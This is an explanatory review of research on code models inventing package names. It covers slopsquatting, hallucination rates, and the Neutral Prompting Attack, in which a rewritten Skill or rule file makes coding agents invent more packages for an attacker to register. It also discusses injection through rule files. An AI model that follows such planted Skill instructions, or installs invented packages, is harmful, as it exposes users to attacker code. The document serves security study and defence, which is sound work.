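# How harmless-looking prompts raise hallucination rates in code models

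## Invented packages, coding agents and prompts that ask for no harm

A code model is a large language model that people use to write software. Much of the code it writes relies on packages, which are bundles of reusable code. Developers install them by name from a public package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name a package that is not in the registry, which researchers call a hallucinated package. These are a nuisance and also a security problem, because anyone can claim the unused name. Models also invent functions and shell commands, but researchers have mostly measured invented packages. In 2026, researchers reported that some instructions containing no harmful request can make a model invent more packages.

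### How a model comes to name a package

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software around it picks one. A package name is a few of these tokens in a row. When a user asks for a script that extracts tables from PDF files, the model continues the pattern of the many similar scripts in its training data, most of which start by loading a package. Nothing in this process looks up the package name, so the model produces real and invented names the same way, and they read equally well.

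*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), a plain-language article, attributes invented packages to randomness in how a model chooses tokens. The larger study behind it, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), partly supports this. Hallucinations increased as the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. But when they limited the choice to the most likely tokens, the rate rose slightly. This suggests that the invented name is often the model's best guess rather than a result of chance.

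It is less clear why a model's best guess would be a wrong name. A Python package can have one name for installing and another for importing into code. Developers install the imaging library as "pillow", for example, but import it as "PIL". Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests that models learn from tutorials and posts to use import names in install commands, and that they also overapply naming conventions. Spracklen and colleagues tested some simpler explanations and found that they account for few of the invented names. Packages since deleted from PyPI made up 0.17% of the invented Python names, and real JavaScript packages made up 8.7%. Only 13.4% of invented names were within two characters of a real name, so most are not typos, and nearly half differed from the closest real name by six characters or more. Spracklen and colleagues list the cause as an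 open question.

A hallucination in this sense refers to something that doesn't exist, such as a package nobody has ever published. Calling a real function with its arguments in the wrong order is a bug instead. The distinction is not always clear. The definition in *PackMonitor* (2026) also includes packages that exist but belong to the wrong programming language. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Strictly speaking, those are not hallucinated packages, though installing one is still risky. Somebody can also register an invented name later, so Churilov judges each name by whether it existed when the model produced it.

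### From a wrong name to an attack

The best-known example comes from *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published in March 2024 by the security researcher Bar Lanyado, who put 2,500 programming questions to several models. The models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer about how to use Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, from the command line. The command-line tool is called "huggingface-cli", but the package that supplies it is "huggingface_hub". The models confused the two names and gave the command "pip install huggingface-cli", where pip is the program that fetches Python packages from PyPI.

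At first no such package existed, so a developer who ran the command got only an error. Then Lanyado registered the name with a harmless package, and the command installed it. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the package had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those were probably by automated mirrors that copy new packages, so the figure is not a count of misled developers. If an attacker had registered the name first, the command would have fetched the attacker's code, which could have run during installation.

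Slopsquatting is registering a package name that models tend to invent, so that anyone who installs the package gets the attacker's code. The word joins "slop", slang for careless AI output, to "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled versions of popular names. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined it and Andrew Nesbitt spread it, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attacker never has to contact the developer or the company that runs the model. Churilov notes that registering a name takes an email address, and that neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload. Once the attacker has registered the name, checking that the package exists before installing it no longer helps.

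### How often models invent packages without any attack

The usual point of comparison is a study by Spracklen and colleagues, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They used popular questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, as prompts, and had a language model write more coding tasks from the descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models generated Python code, and fourteen of them also generated JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

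Package names were difficult to extract from those samples. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, and the name in an import line may differ from the package's name. So the team also gave each sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code needed. They separately asked the model which packages the original task needed. They counted any name missing from a January 2024 list of the registry's contents as hallucinated.

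The models produced 2.23 million package names this way, and 19.7% of them were invented. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. These are percentages of package names rather than answers, and most of the names must have come from the follow-up questions, since install commands were so rare. The rates therefore measure how readily a model names packages that do not exist, not the chance that a developer who copies an answer will install one.

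An attacker cares less about the average hallucination rate than about whether the same invented name recurs. The researchers took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of those names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% never came back. The names therefore seem to fall into two groups, flukes and stable errors, and the stable ones are worth registering. Different models mostly invented different names, though, and 81% of the names appeared in only one model's output.

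All of those models are now old. In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) and collected 199,840 responses. The first version of the results, in May, gave rates between 4.62% and 6.10%. For a November revision that replaced those figures, Churilov checked each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart, and counted a name as missing only if every check agreed. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth, mainly because the earlier versions had counted correct code as wrong when a real package is imported under a different name.

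| Study | Models | Share of package names that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 3 commercial | 5.2% on average |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 13 open | 21.7% on average |
| Churilov, November 2026 revision | 5 newer, one of them open | 3.63% to 5.02% |

Between 2.15% and 3.39% of responses contained at least one invented package. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model, was in the middle of the group at 4.80%, so the earlier gap between open and commercial models has disappeared at this level. The five models also shared 104 invented names, and an attacker who registers one of them could reach customers of several companies at once.

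The 2024 rates are less comparable with the newer ones than they appear in the table. Churilov read names from install commands and import lines, whereas the earlier team relied largely on asking the models to list them. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have entered training data, which would lower the newer rates. GPT-5.4-mini also declined, or returned nothing usable, on 31.51% of prompts, which lowers its rate per response. Still, only a large error could account for the drop from 20% to 5%.

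In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight small open models, by contrast, had an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% on Python. One with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named. Wrongly counting Python's standard library modules, which don't need to be installed, as missing packages raises the average to 32.3%.

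### Skills and rule files

In the measurements so far, a person asks a question and a model answers it. A coding agent runs a model in a loop with tools, so the model's output can also open files, execute commands and install packages on the user's machine, sometimes without anyone reading each command first. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, write the agent's input as X = ⟨s, q, r, C⟩, where s is the system prompt (the agent's general instructions), q is the user's request (the only part the user types), r is a rule file, and C is optional context such as existing source code.

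A rule file is a text file of standing instructions for a coding agent, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and kept in a project's main folder. It might tell the agent which tests to run or how to format a commit message. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found such a file in 26.3% of them. The median set of instructions was 818 words long.

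Wang and colleagues describe downloading and sharing ready-made rule files as common, but Zarzycki's count suggests that popular projects do not copy much. Only 3.4% of the instruction sets shared a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners. More of them, 15.8%, bore the signature of a command that drafts the file automatically, and project members had edited four in five after creating them. We can infer little from this about private projects, or about beginners who want something that works right away. A developer who downloads a project and starts an agent inside it also gets the project's instructions, so a stranger's rule file can arrive without the developer looking for it.

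Skills are shared more freely. A Skill is a reusable text file of instructions that a coding agent loads and follows across tasks, sometimes with scripts and reference files. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it. Writing a Skill requires no programming. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) lists Skills, rule files and system prompts as things developers import from online sources. The dataset in *Context Matters* (2026) holds 238,180 distinct Skills from public marketplaces. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the major marketplaces require no security review before publication.

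One download can affect so much later work because of how agents load these files. An agent reads a rule file at the start of every session. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), it also loads the name and description of every installed Skill at startup, but reads the full text only when the model judges the Skill relevant to the task. An agent would seldom read the full text of a spreadsheet Skill, but a Skill on good Python style is relevant to almost any Python request. The user approves a Skill once, and Li and colleagues describe how that approval carries over to all later sessions, and even to text that the Skill's publisher changes afterwards.

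### What the attacker controls

The attacker in Spracklen and colleagues' study controls almost nothing. They query the same models as everyone else, note which invented package names come up, and register some. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Neutral Prompting Attack (NPA), which rewrites a Skill, without naming a target package, so that an agent invents more packages. The attacker in this paper can also write, alter or distribute a Skill or rule file, but cannot touch the model's weights or training data, the package manager, the user's requests or the user's machine. The user need not be unusually careless; they ask for ordinary things, expect working code with install commands, and do not look up every package in the registry.

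The text names no package, so even with the extra power, the attacker still has to work out which names the user's agent will invent, then register them before the agent tries to install them.

The threat model overlaps with two better-known kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content it would otherwise refuse, and it is usually typed by the person who wants that content. Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or a rule file, to make it serve someone other than its user. Wang and colleagues describe the model as performing the attacker's task instead of its intended one.

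With NPA, the agent still does the user's task. Only the odds change. Write M(S, q) for the output of a model M that has loaded Skill S and received request q, and let H mean that this output contains at least one hallucinated package. Hsu and colleagues then require that

Pr[H(M(S_attack, q))] > Pr[H(M(S_normal, q))].

The right-hand side is the baseline rate, which is how often the model hallucinates under an ordinary Skill. It has to be measured on the same model, with the same requests and the same way of counting. A Skill under which a fifth of all package names were invented would be alarming on Claude Haiku 4.5, but that rate would be below the baseline for some small open models.

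## Theory and question-answering experiments on wording and uncertainty

Hsu and colleagues define NPA by its result, a higher chance that an answer contains an invented package. The definition does not specify how a harmless instruction could cause this. At least four mechanisms are possible, and each would show up differently in a model's answers.

### Four possible explanations

The instruction to explore unusual options may spread the model's probability over more candidates, making it more likely to choose lower-probability names, which are less likely to exist. If so, sending the same request many times would produce a wider variety of names under the attack than under an ordinary Skill. Spracklen and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this explanation because they suggest that an invented name is often already the model's best guess.

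The model may name more packages per answer. An answer with ten names is more likely to contain a mistake than an answer with two, even if the model is as accurate about each name as before. The share of answers with an invented package would then go up while the share of names that are invented stayed the same. Counting the packages per answer would be enough to check this.

Another possibility is that an instruction to leave nothing out makes the model guess a package name where it would otherwise have abstained. Under an ordinary Skill, a model that can't identify a suitable package might report that, or use only Python's standard library. If the instruction turns those answers into guesses, most of the newly invented packages would come from requests for which the model had previously named no package, and previously correct answers would stay correct.

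The model may instead just be following instructions. If a Skill calls for novel packages and the model can't name a real one, an invented one satisfies the Skill. This could happen even if the model has good information about which packages exist. To test this, a researcher could ask about each invented name in a separate conversation, without the Skill. If the model mostly identifies the names as invented, lack of information is not the cause. If the instructions are the cause, adding a line to the Skill that requires existing packages should also remove much of the effect.

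These explanations can all be true at once. An instruction to be creative might make a model list more packages, choose more unusual ones and give names where it would otherwise have replied "I don't know of any", all in the same answer.

### Why models guess

The best-developed theory concerns guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it to both stages of a model's training.

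In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues relate the errors it then makes to a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and plausible errors when the two kinds are equally common. Any language model can do this sorting: it labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

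error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the share of errors in the text the model generates, and the misclassification rate is the share of statements it labels wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and their total probability in the training data. When plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small, the last two terms are negligible, so a model that mislabels 10% of statements will generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

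True statements are hardest to tell from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Package names are only partly like birthdays, because many follow naming conventions. A model can often use these conventions to work out what a package would be called, but they don't show whether anyone ever published it.

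The second stage, post-training, could in principle teach a model to admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. When a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can't lower the score and sometimes raises it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use this kind of grading, including SWE-bench, where a model's change to a program either passes the tests or fails.

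Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model that has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

and this is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure should expect to lose 3 points by answering. At t = 0 a wrong answer costs nothing and the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues note that a prompt could express this last case in ordinary words, as an instruction to make a best guess even when unsure.

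A harmless-looking Skill could therefore encourage guessing, because a line telling an agent never to leave a gap in its answer resembles a confidence threshold near zero. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether today's models adjust their guessing to a stated threshold. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If wording does so little to stop a model from guessing, a line like the Skill's may not increase guessing much either.

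An instruction against abstaining could change many answers from a model like GPT-5.4-mini, which often declined Churilov's coding prompts, but few from a model that already names a package nearly every time.

### Semantic entropy and confident inventions

Several of these papers explain hallucination by uncertainty, and a common way to measure that is semantic entropy, which captures how widely a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations. A researcher asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

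SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. (Some versions weight each answer by its probability under the model instead of counting answers.) The grouping matters because answers can differ in wording and agree in content. An answer that installs "pillow" and another that imports "PIL" refer to the same package.

Suppose a model answers a request for a package ten times. Nine answers recommend one package and one recommends another. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It rises as the answers scatter:

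| How the ten answers split by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 nats |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 nats |
| All different | 2.30 nats |

The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true. If the model invents the same package ten times, the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten identical correct answers. A model can therefore fabricate without being uncertain. This seems to be common with packages, since many of the invented names in Spracklen and colleagues' study recurred every time they repeated the prompt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that hallucinate with certainty even when they have learned the right answer.

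Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, found a similar pattern in a different kind of coding error. They gave 899 programming tasks to 12 models and tested whether each program worked and whether it was secure. For 86% of the 14,495 programs that worked but were insecure, every other program the same model wrote for the same task at the same temperature was also insecure. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because most of the models wrote only three programs per task at each temperature, so there were usually at most two others to compare.

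The models' uncertainty was also a poor predictor of whether their programs were secure. Rahman and colleagues measured it from the probabilities of the tokens in each program. A randomly chosen insecure program had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen secure one 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On one benchmark the figure was 47%, so the models were slightly more confident about their insecure programs there.

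They also prove a limit on what confident code can reveal:

I(β(P); W) ≤ E[Σ Hₜ]

W is a stretch of the program P, and β(P) is any property of the finished program, such as whether it is secure. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one can learn about one thing from another. Hₜ is the entropy of the model's choice at token t, and the right-hand side is the expected total entropy over the stretch. If the model was almost certain of every token in a line, that total is close to zero, so one can learn almost nothing from the line about whether the program is secure. This is because a model that always writes the same line for a task writes it in both its secure and its insecure programs.

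The same reasoning applies to install commands. If a model always answers a request with the same command, its token probabilities cannot show whether the package exists, so that information has to come from another source, such as the registry. This limit doesn't apply to a second model that reviews the finished code. Using such a reviewer, Rahman and colleagues picked a secure program in 74% of the cases where a model had written both secure and insecure ones, compared with 54% for a random choice.

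Insecure code passes its ordinary tests, but a command that names an invented package fails at once unless an attacker has registered the name.

### Rewording questions to cause errors

Researchers first provoked hallucinations deliberately with nonsense prompts. In 2023, Yao and colleagues used a model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, to find strings of apparently random tokens that made the model give a false answer they had chosen in advance. The method requires access to the model's internals. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it for comparison in *The Illusionist's Prompt*, each prompt took nearly an hour to produce, and a filter for improbable text detected all of them.

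One study used a method that keeps the text fluent. GPT-4o rewrote ordinary questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions, to make them less readable, less formal or less concrete. GPT-4o then answered the rewritten questions, and people checked the answers.

| Questions | Change in the matching language score | Factual answers | Equivalent out of 12 |
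|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 91.67% | 11 |
| Less readable | 89.08 to 55.84 | 75.00% | 9 |
| Less formal | 51.15 to 50.50 | 83.33% | 10 |
| Less concrete | 2.95 to 2.44 | 66.67% | 8 |

Wang and colleagues give no sample size for this comparison. All four percentages are exact twelfths, which the full set of 817 questions could not produce, so people probably checked 12 answers of each kind or a small multiple of 12. If they checked 12, the largest drop is three answers, and three changed answers would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. The formality score also hardly changed, so that row barely tests formality.

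Their main experiment, which combined all the kinds of rewriting, provides stronger evidence. It tested four models on TruthfulQA, with GPT-4o scoring each answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 10. Average scores rose for every model, for example from 3.89 to 6.09 for LLaMA-2 and from 2.45 to 4.13 for Gemini 2.0. Two human experts who scored some of the answers found a smaller increase. For GPT-4o's answers, their scores rose by 2.00 points, compared with 3.15 for the automatic scores. The effect therefore looks real, though the automatic scores probably exaggerate it.

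The cause is less clear, because the rewriting often changed the question. The rewritten questions scored only 0.66 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where an identical question scores 1 and a random one scores 0.07. In one case, a question about the best medicine became one about whether the best remedy is still undiscovered. A sensible answer to the new question could easily count as an error against the original reference answer. When Wang and colleagues tested each kind of rewriting separately, most of the effect came from making the wording less concrete, which is also the change most likely to alter the meaning.

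Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to higher semantic entropy, which rose with all three kinds of rewriting. But they measured entropy on LLaMA-2-7B, whereas the percentages in the table are for GPT-4o. LLaMA-2 also hallucinated more in the main experiment, but they do not show that the questions with the highest entropy were the ones it got wrong. A vaguer question also has more reasonable answers, so its entropy would rise even if the model invented nothing. They describe their work as largely empirical and leave the mechanism for later.

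Other researchers have tried to keep the meaning fixed. Liang, Peng and colleagues (*SECA*, NeurIPS 2025) started with 347 multiple-choice questions that all seven target models answered correctly, then looked for rewordings that raised the probability of a particular wrong option. A checking model rejected any rewording that added information, left out something essential or changed the correct answer, and human annotators largely agreed with the automatic evaluations. Liang and colleagues report a higher success rate than an earlier token-based attack, with almost no changes of meaning. Longer questions with a more varied vocabulary were more likely to work.

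This design rules out several of the explanations above. The model has to choose one of four options, so it cannot give more answers than before, and nothing in the question calls for novelty. The remaining explanation is that wording alone shifts probability from the right answer to a less likely wrong one. The experiment shows that such wordings exist, but it does not show that users or Skill authors would often write them. Liang and colleagues expected them to be rare and searched for them deliberately. The models also began with a perfect record on these questions, so their accuracy could only fall.

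*REALISTA* (ICML 2026) addresses the same problem with a method meant to search a wide range of wordings while preserving the question's meaning. Attacks that edit text directly tend to preserve meaning but cover only a limited range of wordings. Attacks that work on a model's internal representations can search more widely, but the results are often no longer valid rephrasings once converted back into text.

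All of these are deliberate attacks. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead looked for patterns in 369,837 existing questions. They call these real-world queries, though all come from 13 question-answering benchmarks. GPT-4o answered up to six paraphrases of each question, and they sorted the questions into three risk levels by how many answers were hallucinations. A language model labelled features of each question, such as vagueness or negation.

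Vague questions had 2.38 times the odds of falling into a higher risk level, and questions with complex clauses had 1.76 times the odds. Answerable questions had only 0.33 times the odds, and rare words made little difference (1.10). Questions with more clauses had lower odds (0.77), which is hard to reconcile with the higher odds for complex clauses. The hallucination score combines a model's yes-or-no verdict with two measures of text similarity. Because the verdict carries 60% of the weight and the cut-off is 50%, the similarity measures never change whether an answer counts as a hallucination.

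These are associations, and a vague question may also be about a harder subject. Watson and colleagues found enough comparable questions to estimate separate effects for vagueness and clause complexity, but they warn against treating answerability as a cause. Still, one would expect the association with answerability if models guess when no good answer is available. A coding request that doesn't specify a package is vague in a similar way, although none of these benchmarks tests package names.

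### The same method applied to packages

Hsu and colleagues included the Illusionist method as a comparison in their NPA experiments, and it had almost no effect on how often models invented packages. If convoluted wording makes a model uncertain, and uncertainty makes it fabricate, the method should have produced more invented packages too. The table gives hallucination success rates, the share of responses with at least one invented package, for one of their four sets of coding prompts.

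| Model | Ordinary Skill | Illusionist method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 5.21% | 5.26% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3.53% | 3.83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.85% | 8.31% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 37.22% | 40.28% |

Four models and four sets of prompts give 16 such comparisons. The rate rose in seven and fell in nine, and the average change was 0.03 percentage points.

Hsu and colleagues' test of the Illusionist method may not have been fair. Wang and colleagues used the method to rewrite the question itself, but an NPA attacker can change only the Skill, not what the user types. Hsu and colleagues list the method alongside their Skill variants, so they probably applied it to the Skill. The model would then have read a convoluted style guide followed by a clear coding request, and the clear request may be what matters. If they rewrote the requests instead, they applied the method as intended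 but let its attacker change the user's request, which an NPA attacker cannot do.

NPA tries many versions of a Skill and keeps those that produce the most invented packages, whereas the Illusionist method does not select for packages. The tasks also differ, since TruthfulQA questions invite a false belief, while many coding tasks can be solved with a well-known package. The null result therefore does little to undermine the original findings on factual questions, but it makes it doubtful that confusing language alone leads to invented packages.

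NPA, by contrast, raised the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same prompts from 3.53% to 57.76%, and some of the Skills printed in the paper include explicit requests for experimental packages. This is consistent with the model following a request for novelty. So is a test of separate kinds of wording on the same model, in which instructions to be creative raised the rate to 44.60% while instructions to be exhaustive left it at 3.57%. Instructions to be exhaustive would presumably make the model name more packages and abstain less, but either they did not have those effects or the effects were too small to produce more invented packages. Hsu and colleagues do not report the number of packages per answer, which would help distinguish these explanations.

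The model might treat a request for creativity as a request for new packages, or it might spread its probability over less likely names. Semantic entropy would help separate the two, since a model that makes up the same package each time has an entropy of zero. Hsu and colleagues did not measure semantic entropy or any other form of internal uncertainty, and they list the lack of internal analysis as a limitation.

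The closest measure they report is the percentage of invented names that are unique, which fell from 73.7% under the ordinary Skill to 54.4% under NPA. They take this as a sign that NPA concentrates the model's inventions on certain names, which would count against the idea that it scatters them. But the percentage would tend to fall anyway as a model invents more names, because each new one has more earlier names to repeat. They count 232 different invented names under the ordinary Skill and 2,707 under NPA. If those counts come from the same runs as the percentages, the model invented names about 315 times under the ordinary Skill and nearly 5,000 times under NPA. A fairer comparison would draw 315 of the NPA inventions at random and count how many were different. Even that would mix names from different requests, whereas semantic entropy compares repeated answers to the same request.

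## Controlled tests of ordinary wording in coding requests

NPA depends on searching for wording that makes a model invent packages. Ordinary developers vary their wording without such a search. One asks politely, another mentions a deadline, and a third pastes in a ticket. If these differences change how often a model invents packages, the problem can occur without an attack. Several experiments seem to show such an effect, but in most of them the prompt itself contained a false name.

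### Planted names

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of package hallucination. In an induced hallucination, the prompt asks for a nonexistent package and the model writes code that uses it. In a natural hallucination, the model comes up with the name itself. Across 11 models and three programming languages, induced hallucinations were nearly twice as common as natural ones, though Krishna and colleagues caution that they made far fewer attempts to induce them.

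*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* reports a larger difference. Six models wrote programs for 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use common libraries, and for 100 requests that named niche or invented libraries. After the researchers accounted for packages whose import name differs from their install name, none of the 1,134 programs for the ordinary tasks imported a missing package, while 244 of the 600 programs for the other requests did (41%). Newer models were not reliably better. DeepSeek-v4-pro used a missing package in 51 of its 100 programs for the niche or invented libraries, compared with 45 for the much smaller and older CodeLlama 7B.

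The zero for ordinary tasks probably understates the risk. BigCodeBench tasks typically call for a mainstream library, so the model is less likely to invent one. With a broader set of prompts, Churilov found an invented package in 2% to 3% of responses.

A planted name tests whether a model notices a false assumption in the request. Failing to notice is a real weakness, and an attacker could exploit it by spreading the name in tutorials or forum posts. But such tests provide little evidence about neutral wording, because an NPA Skill plants no name. Testing neutral wording requires prompts that change only the tone of a request (urgent, casual, official) or its scope (how much the user asks for, or how unusual the answer should be).

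Some experiments mix prompts that plant a package name with prompts that don't. On the prompts that Raj and Sahu designed as bait, a small model still produced flagged names after a retry 40% to 73% of the time, compared with 0% to 10% on routine requests. Some of the bait prompts named packages, while others asked for the "newest and most capable" library. *Library Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code* (2025), by Twist and colleagues, studied developers' own phrasing. According to *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), by Dasu, Kundu and Tan, that study shows that misspellings and future-dated requests trigger invented imports. A misspelling plants a name, but a request for a library from a future year only asks for something the model cannot know about.

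### Requests that cannot be met

Dasu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy, each with a note explaining why. Some require the mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others involve plausible things that do not exist, including packages, compiler flags and protocols. A third group contains misspelled package names, libraries from the wrong programming language, altered textbook problems, and a few open tasks that contain no planted error and are used to test whether the model invents something.

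The test also includes 91 solvable controls, each made by slightly editing an impossible request, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one. Without them, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Seventeen open-weight models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each of the 361 prompts once, producing 6,137 responses.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each response together with the note and labelled it a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. A response that warned a package might not exist but used it anyway counted as a hallucination, and one that corrected a misspelled name counted as correct. One of the researchers also labelled 138 responses by hand, and these labels matched Claude's on 94% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The true agreement may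 be a little lower, because the researcher rechecked every label that differed from Claude's before calculating it.

On the impossible requests, 54% of responses were hallucinations, 31% were refusals and 15% were other sound answers, such as a corrected spelling. The best model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on 23% of these requests and the worst, CodeLlama 7B, on 90%. The models answered 95% of the 1,547 control prompts correctly and refused only one, so they could probably refuse much more often before they began to turn down reasonable requests.

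Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities, but less so at recognising invented names:

| Model size | Mathematical and other theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that do not exist | Invented npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

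All but the five largest models ran in a compressed form, so size may not explain all of the improvement. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which differ mainly in size, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger hallucinated on 80% of the requests for plausible but nonexistent things, and the smaller on 79%.

This difference makes sense if models learn what is impossible from textbooks and papers that explain it, since nobody writes articles about packages that were never published. A model can only infer that a package name is false from its absence in the training data, and many real packages are also absent because they are obscure or new.

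When DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, was asked for an invented npm package that loads settings from a file, it gave an install command, a list of options, a version for a second language and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted the same false name.

Models hallucinated on 94% of requests for plausible npm packages that do not exist, but on only 14% of requests with a misspelled real name. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with those that look ordinary. At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. A misspelled name is close to one the model has seen many times, so the model is likely to produce the correct spelling even if it never detects the mistake, while an invented name has no correct spelling to produce. The contrast is also largest for npm. The rate was 63% for invented PyPI packages and 33% for invented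 Java interfaces.

Most of the hallucinations came without a warning. In 66% of them the model gave complete code with no caveat, and in another 13% it solved a different problem without saying so. In 19% it expressed doubt but still wrote the code. These shares are rough, because the judge and the human labeller agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the cases that both called hallucinations. The three models that hallucinated least expressed doubt in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models.

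When prompts asked for plausible but nonexistent things, in 77% of the hallucinations the code installed, imported or called something that does not exist. In another 18%, the code used only real packages, and the model attached the invented name to it in a comment or explanation. That code would run and pass a check against the registry, and it would give an attacker nothing to register.

### Ten ways of framing a request

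The experiment placed each request inside one of ten short templates that supplied an ordinary social setting. The templates added no false names, so they tested the effect of tone.

| How the request was framed | Number of requests | Hallucination rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% | 52–76% |
| Part of modernising a service | 26 | 63% | 51–75% |
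| A task to implement | 31 | 61% | 51–70% |
| Bare instruction | 30 | 58% | 48–68% |
| Something a tech lead asked for | 29 | 56% | 47–65% |
| Work on a deadline | 24 | 52% | 42–62% |
| Pair programming | 24 | 50% | 38–62% |
| Help-site question | 21 | 49% | 38–60% |
| Casual question | 30 | 44% | 33–54% |
| Question from a learner | 32 | 43% | 32–53% |

The rate was 21 percentage points higher for internal documentation than for casual and learners' questions, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to challenge a request that sounds like approved, routine work, whereas an open question makes it easier to answer that something can't be done. They add that a tool that turns issue-tracker tickets into prompts may therefore be riskier than a chat window.

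The experiment only partly isolates the effect of wording, because each request was given only one frame. The 23 requests framed as documentation were different from the 62 framed as casual or learners' questions, and requests varied widely in difficulty. Eleven caused all 17 models to hallucinate, and ten caused none to. Replacing three documentation requests that caused every model to hallucinate with three that caused none to would have lowered that group's rate by 13 percentage points.

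The assignment was effectively random, so there is no reason to expect a bias towards any frame. The interval allows for chance differences between the requests, but not for the choice to compare the highest of ten rates with the two lowest. Even if framing had no effect, the highest and lowest of ten rates measured this imprecisely would differ by about 17 points on average, and the observed difference is not much larger.

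There are also reasons to think the effect is real. The order of the frames stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request, such as an invented package or a contradictory specification. The three lowest rates all belong to how-to questions, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. However, such a grouping is easier to notice once the results are known. The best test would put every request in every frame, which would take 2,700 prompts per model instead of 270.

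Even taken at face value, the framing effect is small compared with the effect of what the request asks for. Differences between prompts explain 34% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between models explain 15%. The 34% covers everything that varies between prompts, not just wording, including the subject, the programming language and the planted name. The ten rates in the table imply that framing accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

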